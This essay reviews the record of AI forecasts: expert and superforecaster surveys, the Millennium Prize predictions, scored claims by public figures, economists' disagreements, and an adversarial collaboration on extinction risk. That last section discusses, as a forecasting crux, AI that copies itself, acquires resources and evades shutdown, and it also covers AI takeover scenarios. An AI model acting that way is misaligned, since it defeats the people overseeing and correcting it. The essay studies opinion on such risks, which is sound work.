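Most of the tournament's participants were not AI enthusiasts, but a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, attracted people who were. Around the start of 2025, 421 of them forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave at least a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less.

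| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
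| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some of the starting figures are a little too low. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score to 24 per cent. Even so, these are good forecasts of test scores, and much better than assuming no change would have given.

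The same forecasters did worse at predicting revenue and public concern than test scores. They underestimated revenue by nearly half, even though they were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, and they overestimated how much the American public would care about AI. Epoch AI attributes part of this to a lack of data. Forecasters could extrapolate from past test scores, but hardly anyone had good figures on AI's effects.

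Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65 per cent for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, an average of about 0.26, which is slightly worse than answering 50 per cent each time. The forecasters had to predict what the company would report as well as what its models could do. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category during the year.

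Perhaps the most useful result is that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later scored about equally well. The two camps often forecast similar test scores, so those scores can't show which camp is right about AGI. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, while Eli Lifland, who worked on "AI 2027", expects it much sooner. Epoch AI says they mainly disagree about how much we can infer from a high score, so they could both forecast a year's scores correctly and still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

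### The Millennium Prize question

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began collecting monthly forecasts from a panel of experts, as well as from superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project. Arvind Narayanan, a leading technical sceptic, is a co-author, so he helped to set up a test of the kind of forecasts he doubts.

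One of the panel's questions asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven such problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's own report, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered in August and September 2025. The median expert forecast was 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, and the experts' answers varied little between computer science, industry, economics and policy.

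Forecasts varied widely within each group, although the medians were similar. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50 per cent chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10 per cent or less. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), 17 people answered a stricter question, which required an AI system to work independently and a journal to publish the result. Their median date was December 2035.

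Within about a year of the panel's forecasts, AI had solved one of the problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for flowing liquids and gases can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents found an example of such a breakdown in 88 hours, and that another AI model then put the proof into a computer-checkable form in 17 hours. Kai Williams notes that Levent Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's the same day. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

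The panel's question may still not resolve as "Yes" for 2027, because that requires a credible report from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. The institute awards its prize only after a proof has appeared in a suitable publication, two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute does not regard a computer's check as enough, because mathematicians must also understand the proof. The answer could be "Yes" well before the deadline if the panel's organisers count a public statement by the institute as a credible report. If they wait for the institute to accept a solution under its rules, the earliest possible date is late 2028.

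Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the panel, had read those rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he put the chance for 2027 at only 2 per cent because of the two-year wait. He called this discovery "super satisfying" because it would improve his Brier score. For 2030, when the rules mattered less, he gave 40 per cent, twice the panel's median.

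| Forecast for the end of 2027 | Brier score if the answer is "Yes" | Brier score if the answer is "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert (10%) | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mayland (2%) | 0.96 | 0.0004 |

Nothing about AI differs between the two columns. Mayland read the question carefully, which is a large part of a superforecaster's skill, but his 2 per cent would have badly misled anyone who took it as an estimate of AI's ability in mathematics. He said that a vague question could end up as "100 people forecasting 100 different questions". Some of the low forecasts may have come from people who expected a solution but doubted that it would meet the question's formal requirements.

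Others clearly doubted AI. One panellist, who claimed expertise as a mathematician, thought current AI could not do creative mathematics at this level, and wrote that its new results would be "very easy for top working mathematicians". Another thought the problems needed new kinds of AI that would take years to develop. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president had said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. These doubters were wrong, although they knew the problems far better than most forecasters did.

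Many of the panellists who gave high probabilities relied instead on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and that the result would come within a year and a half. Other panellists dismissed such statements as corporate promotion. Hassabis's deadline passed in July 2026 with the problem still open, and a rival company solved it two months later. He was too optimistic about his own company, but his date was much closer than the median expert's. A reader in 2025 who discounted his claim because he had something to sell would have ignored some of the best evidence available.

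Mathematicians can fairly reply that both the OpenAI agents and Buckmaster's team relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed without AI. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called those two the heroes of the story, according to Quanta Magazine. So the critics were right that the problem needed deep human ideas, but they hadn't considered that people might already have supplied most of them.

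### Kokotajlo, Kurzweil and Marcus

Surveys and tournaments mostly score people the public has never heard of. To judge well-known people fairly, we can hold them all to one standard and count a claim only if its author published it in advance, gave a date, and said something others could check. The table applies this standard to two claims each by Daniel Kokotajlo, Ray Kurzweil and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the AI industry's most persistent critics.

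| Claim | Due | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (2021): the largest models will cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train | 2023 | Close. Sam Altman said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million |
| Kokotajlo (2021): AI will play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as experts | 2025 | Arguably came true in 2022, with Meta's program Cicero |
| Kurzweil (1999): people will create most text by speaking to a computer | 2009 | Wrong |
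| Kurzweil: a computer will pass the Turing test | 2029 | Open, though chatbots have passed short versions |
| Marcus (2022): AI will manage no more than two of five named tasks | End of 2029 | Open |
| Marcus (2024): no massive advance this year, and no GPT-5 unless it disappoints | End of 2024 | Half right. GPT-5 came in August 2025, but OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 |

Kokotajlo's claims come from "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story he posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It predicted a wave of hype about chatbots in 2023, with angry essays about whether they really understood anything, and useful AI assistants by 2026. These predictions were impressively accurate. He was much less accurate about politics. He expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories, which has happened far less than he described.

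The story contains no probabilities, so it can't be given a Brier score. It is also hard to say how much credit each detail deserves, because some would have been easy to guess in 2021.

Kokotajlo's date for AGI has moved several times. When he and his co-authors published "AI 2027" in April 2025, his own median estimate was 2028, a year later than the scenario's title suggests. By the end of that year he had moved it to around 2030. Honest forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, though critics took this revision as an admission of failure. But revisions make forecasters hard to score, because if they revise often enough, their last estimate before AGI arrives will be nearly right, however bad the earlier ones were. A fair score would use the estimates on record on dates fixed in advance.

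Ray Kurzweil's record shows why forecasters shouldn't grade their own predictions. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009, most of them from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and judged 127 of them, or 86 per cent, correct or essentially correct. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to grade a similar list, and they found only about half of the predictions true or mostly true. In 2020 volunteers graded the book's predictions for 2019 and found only about a quarter true or mostly true.

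Getting half its predictions right after ten years is still respectable for a book about technology, since many of them were specific. But accuracy fell between ten and twenty years, which is a reason for caution about anyone's distant dates. Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, now looks fairly safe. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people who chatted for five minutes with both a human and GPT-4.5 took the AI for the human 73 per cent of the time. The rules of Kurzweil's public bet on the question with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor require much longer conversations.

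Marcus has done more than most critics to make himself checkable. In 2022, after Elon Musk had said that he would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet. AI would have to do at least three of five things for Musk to win:

- explain what is going on in a film
- answer questions about a novel
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs
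- turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

Musk never accepted. The work on Navier-Stokes suggests that AI is now close to the last of these, if not already there, while the kitchen task looks much harder.

In December 2024 Marcus found someone who would bet with him, Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage agreed to give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice unless AI could do at least eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027. If it could, Marcus would give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. At these odds, the bet is fair only if AI has about a 91 per cent chance of succeeding (20,000 ÷ 22,000). If Marcus wins, it will show that Brundage was overconfident, but not that Marcus was especially perceptive, because anyone who gave AI less than a 91 per cent chance should have been happy to take his side.

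Marcus's most famous statement, his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", doesn't meet the standard because it gave no date by which progress would stop and no measure of progress. Marcus can fairly say that he was writing about reliability, and chatbots do still make things up. But few people who read that title in 2022 would have expected the same general approach to solve two Millennium Prize problems within five years.

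### Claims that nobody can score

Many non-technical critics have no record of scored forecasts. When Mark O'Connell argues that apocalyptic talk helps the industry raise money, he is describing the present, and no future event will prove him wrong. Freddie deBoer's point that every generation expects a great break in history is about the past. Tim Maudlin's look-up table argument is about what intelligence is. None of these claims is a forecast, so none should be scored as a success or a failure. But a critic who calls a forecaster's date absurd without offering a probability avoids the forecaster's risk of being scored wrong.

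Critics have done better on harm to people who use AI. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, warned that people would find meaning in fluent text from a system with no grasp of the truth. Two years later a judge in New York fined two lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. At the end of 2022 Marcus predicted that the first death linked to a chatbot would happen in 2023. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with one, and his widow blamed the chatbot.

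These warnings depended more on understanding how people behave than on understanding how fast AI would improve. They were also easier to get right than a date for AGI, because once many millions of people use a product, somebody will almost certainly misuse it or come to harm. A prediction that some harm will occur is therefore little evidence of how common it will be.

Predictions about elections have been less accurate. Before the 2024 elections, journalists, officials and many AI researchers expected a flood of convincing fakes. Sayash Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in those elections and found that half were not intended to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Kokotajlo, who foresaw the chatbots, made much the same mistake about propaganda as people who knew far less about the technology.

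## Surveys of what experts, forecasters and the public expect

Most questions about AGI can't be scored yet, so people who want to know what experts think usually turn to surveys. Surveys can show where groups differ and whether a group gives roughly the same answer when the question is repeated or reworded. If the answer changes a lot, outsiders have little reason to defer to it.

### A panel that answers every month

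The Forecasting Research Institute recruited more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to run for three years. The panel's members underestimated AI's chances on the Millennium Prize problems. The experts who answered the second survey included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Many of these experts have presumably never trained a model.

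Some of the questions have a definite outcome, such as a test score. For others, the organisers may ask members to predict what the panel itself will say. titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that this format is easy to misreport. The AGI question uses this format. Members estimate how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

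The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers from April and May 2026. The median expert put the chance at 80 per cent and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also said 80 per cent, and 2047. It would be easy to quote 2050 as the experts' date for AGI, but that date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without the assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly:

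0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The experts gave a 75% chance that AGI, if it arrives at all, will arrive before 2065, so their answers imply an even chance of AGI by about 2057.

The table adds results from the next survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AI is as likely as not to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
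| Chance of a major harm from AI by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI to be good for the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42% |
| AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters are the most likely to expect a major harm, defined as an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, but they are also the most positive about AI overall. The public thinks such an event much less likely than the other groups do, but is the least positive about AI. "Optimist" and "pessimist" are therefore poor labels for these groups.

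The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Members gave all these answers before AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem in September.

### Nine months of changed minds

The table's ten-point scale is Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, all three groups raised their forecasts. Superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts did, which halved the gap between those two groups, while the public barely raised theirs.

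Individual panellists changed their forecasts more than these averages suggest. About 15 per cent raised their forecast by more than a full level, which is the distance from credit cards to electricity, and 11 per cent lowered theirs by as much. About one in four therefore now hold a very different view from the one they held in 2025.

Short-term forecasts went out of date even faster. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Much the same had happened in late 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems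 to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. According to a note beneath the post, the set had only 15 problems and earlier models had together solved three of them, so the jump was smaller than it looks.

These misses are in the same direction as those in the 2022 tournament. But test scores alone can't settle the panel's date for AGI, as AI Digest's 2025 survey showed, so the misses aren't enough reason to move that date forward too.

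### What economists disagree about

A forecast of AI's economic effects combines a guess about AI with a guess about the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) by surveying 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

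They described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 per cent. The economists then forecast economic growth, both taking everything into account and assuming each scenario in turn.

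Asking both ways can separate two kinds of disagreement. Suppose two economists agree that growth will be 2 per cent a year normally and 4 per cent with rapid AI, but one gives rapid AI a 10 per cent chance and the other 40 per cent. Their overall forecasts are 2.2 and 2.8 per cent, and they differ only because the economists disagree about how likely rapid AI is. If both had given it a 10 per cent chance but expected different growth from it, their disagreement would be only about its economic effects.

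With dozens of economists, the calculation takes four steps:

1. Each economist gives a low, middle and high forecast. Karger and colleagues turn these into a curve that gives the probability of every growth rate, both overall and for the rapid scenario. From those two curves they work out the average and spread for the slow and moderate scenarios combined.
2. They pool everyone's forecasts and measure the total spread as a variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.
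3. They split the variance into the part that lies within a scenario and the part that comes from not knowing which scenario will happen.
4. They split each of those parts again, into economists' own uncertainty and differences between economists.

This produces four shares. The table adds together the two that come from economists' own uncertainty.

| Economists' forecast | Own uncertainty | Different views of what AI would do | Different views of AI progress |
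|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2050 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 88.2% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |

About 98 per cent of the disagreement over growth in 2030 (16.1 out of 16.4) concerns how a given level of AI would affect it. Karger and colleagues found the same pattern in the other groups.

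The last column is so small partly because these economists don't expect even rapid AI to change growth much. Their median growth forecast for 2030 is 2.5 per cent overall and 3.3 per cent in the rapid scenario. If rapid AI adds about one percentage point to growth, an economist who gives it a 20 per cent chance instead of 7 per cent raises her overall forecast by only 0.13 points. But some technologists have discussed growth of 30 per cent a year. Among people who expected rapid AI to bring such growth, the same difference in probability would change the forecast by more than 3 points, and the argument would be mostly about AI. Cunningham could therefore be right about the people he had in mind.

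One weakness of the method is that it treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, so it counts disagreement over which to expect as disagreement about economics. Economists did disagree about this, with the middle half giving slow progress a probability of anywhere from 17 to 60 per cent. But their growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only about 0.6 points apart, so a rough calculation suggests that correcting this would move just one or two of the 16.1 percentage points. People may also have imagined different things when they read the same description, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. The written explanations suggest that most people who departed from the description did so in a similar way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

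Knowing how AI companies train models is therefore less useful in this dispute than knowing how firms adopt technology, how workers change jobs and how governments respond. Even if an AI researcher could prove that the rapid scenario was coming, most of the disagreement would remain, because economists expected growth of 3.5 per cent by the late 2040s in that scenario and AI experts expected 5.3 per cent. The economists may still be wrong. They mostly reasoned from electricity, cars and personal computers, none of which could do research, and their own uncertainty was far larger than their disagreements.

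Knowledge of AI is more relevant to questions about AI progress itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study of whether the progress between 2018 and 2024 could soon be repeated in two years. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20 per cent chance and superforecasters 8 per cent. When forecasters assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, their estimate rose to 18 per cent.

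### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The most widely quoted dates for human-level AI come from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The organisers randomly asked each researcher either when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, or when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

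The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every job by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, and in the 2022 survey they were 104 years apart (2060 and 2164). The gaps are surprising because a job is more or less a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. Only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about such a job will probably give a later date.

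A smaller change in wording also made a large difference. Some researchers were asked to name the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others were asked for probabilities at fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, and their answers put the 50 per cent point 34 years away.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the survey's two main questions and reporting a range, from a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 to an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This is better than quoting whichever date suits one's argument. But it averages two answers that can't both be right, and quite possibly no surveyed researcher would endorse the result.

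These forecasts are now dated. The paper came out in a journal in October 2025, two years after the survey it reports. The researchers surveyed expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI has since solved several such problems. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

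### Who replies

About 15 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 per cent of participants gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Among all the researchers contacted, the share could be as low as 6 per cent (0.38 × 0.15) if none of those who didn't respond held that view, or above 90 per cent if they all did. One reader of the results suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had ignored the invitation.

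AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that this had much effect. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 per cent of people who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, 5 per cent. Women were about a third less likely than average to reply, and people who had studied in Asia were about a sixth less likely. Those who had studied in Asia tended to expect human-level AI sooner, so their lower response rate probably made the forecast later.

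Only 7.6 per cent of the survey's respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This is evidence against bias in the survey, but it also weakens the case for deferring to the results, because the other respondents were mostly giving quick answers to a question outside their work.

Karger and colleagues asked experts to spend much more time thinking, about eight hours, and paid them $100 an hour. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 (3 per cent) finished. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited. Giving more weight to the under-represented groups changed the results little, but weighting by age or continent can't correct for whatever makes someone willing to spend a working day on a survey.

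A high response rate doesn't solve the problem either. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* mentions a poll at a 2011 conference on machine intelligence in which 41 per cent of those present took part. That was only 35 people, all of whom had chosen to attend. Self-selection is even stronger in open surveys such as AI Digest's, which attracted people who expected AGI soon.

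### The same number for different reasons

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals, which may mean that technical knowledge has little effect on what people expect. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the top AI companies. That sample is too small to show how common the split is, but LEAP's comparison by profession could easily miss it, because only 20 of the panel's first 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

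Agreement between fields is also weaker evidence if people have relied on the same source. For example, many of the panellists who were hopeful about the Millennium Prize problems relied on Demis Hassabis. The questionnaire can be a shared source too. Karger and colleagues displayed past growth rates prominently beside their questions, and they accept that this may have kept forecasts close to the historical average.

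People sometimes give similar numbers for quite different reasons. In LEAP's survey of late 2025, some members thought that high company valuations and the rush to build data centres were a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies earn far more without hiring. Such differences don't show in a median, but they can show in the written explanations. Murphy and colleagues had collected 1.7 million words of these explanations by November 2025.

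## Structured exchanges between forecasters and critics

Written explanations show how forecasters reason, but not what happens when someone who disagrees questions them. The Forecasting Research Institute examined this through an adversarial collaboration, a study that people on both sides of a dispute carry out together. The project followed the institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and domain experts argued for months about human extinction and hardly persuaded each other.

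### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on 22 people who worked together in April and May 2023. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had each put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended some of this group.

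Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. They then worked as follows:

1. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Most of them also attended question-and-answer sessions with experts, including one from Google DeepMind.
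2. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.
3. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour.
4. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was, usually by 2030, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

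The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
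| Extinction or another very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, and none raised theirs. But three of the six attributed the change to politicians and the public starting to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics.

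Scholars who try adversarial collaboration on other subjects often don't change their minds either. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent said beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they hadn't, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, but the AI groups had to rely mostly on arguments because nobody can observe the outcome for decades.

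Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the remaining gap. At the end, participants listed the best three arguments for each side, and the lists people wrote for their opponents closely matched the ones their opponents wrote for themselves. One sceptic, writing for the concerned side, even complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". The exercise resembles Collins's imitation game, but without blind marking, since the organisers judged the likeness themselves. It is also better evidence about the sceptics than about the concerned group, because the sceptics had extra reading and expert sessions on the case for concern, while Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent on the case for doubt.

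### What an answer is worth

People often call a question a crux if one possible answer would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues also take into account how likely that answer is. If C is the event in the question and U is the catastrophe, they calculate the value of knowing whether C happens as:

P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D measures how far a forecast moves:

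D(new, old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

D is the improvement in score that someone should expect from replacing the old forecast with the new one, if the new one is right. A forecaster's score is the base-10 logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened.

Their example is an imaginary forecaster called Alice, who gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28 per cent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7 per cent. The value of the question to her is:

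0.35 × D(0.28, 0.20) + 0.65 × D(0.157, 0.20)

= 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045

To interpret this number, we need to compare it with the value of a perfect question, whose answer would let Alice know for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For her, that value is about 0.217, so the question about copying and shutdown is worth roughly 2 per cent as much as a perfect one. The better questions the concerned group found were worth about the same.

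Alarming but very unlikely events have little value by this measure. The median sceptic would have raised the risk of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent after two AI disasters of increasing size, but put the chance of such disasters by 2030 at only 0.25 per cent. Sceptics also can't coherently expect to change their minds much. If someone at 0.1 per cent thought they had a 20 per cent chance of soon moving to 1 per cent, their estimate should already be at least 0.2 per cent.

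Five of the questions show how differently the groups would respond to the same news. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row aren't always exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Their risk estimate if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Their risk estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
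| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| The American economy grows by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

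Of the questions due by 2030, each group placed the most value on whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic placed no value on the safety researchers' opinions. Participants probably assumed that people whose judgement they trusted would move only for a good reason, so this is less tribal than it sounds. But each group still had its own list of experts, which is the situation Goldman's novice faces.

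The row on mathematics shows that sceptics thought results like those of 2026 were more likely than the concerned group did, and that neither group expected them to affect the risk much. Proofs of famous conjectures therefore probably wouldn't have settled this dispute, however much they changed people's views of what AI can do.

The question about METR did most to bring pairs of opponents closer together. The report works through one pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2 per cent and Yael put it at 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5 per cent while Blake would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30.3 points. If METR didn't find them by the end of 2030, Yael would go down to 19.4 per cent and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Combining the pair's forecasts gives a 22 per cent chance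 that METR will find them, so the gap they should expect is:

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

The best available question would narrow the gap of nearly 23 points by about one point. On the report's logarithmic measure, it would remove about 5 per cent of the disagreement. Most of that would come from Yael becoming less worried after nothing had happened, rather than from Blake becoming worried.

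These values depend on people knowing how they would react to future events, and there is reason to doubt that they do. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group said two growing AI disasters would raise their estimate to 37 per cent. When given about an hour, they said such disasters would lower it to 17 per cent, perhaps because people would be frightened into acting. They also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but soon afterwards several of them lowered their estimates because of political attention to AI.

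### What was left to disagree about

Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and the sceptics didn't regard their own estimates as reassuring. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one sceptic wrote. The two groups differed most over how soon AI would surpass people at everything that matters, whether it would develop goals that led it to kill everyone, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond.

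Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that these differences come from deeper habits of thought. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and asked why people should expect to do better beside something cleverer than themselves. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations, while the concerned group thought past cases were a poor guide to something so new.

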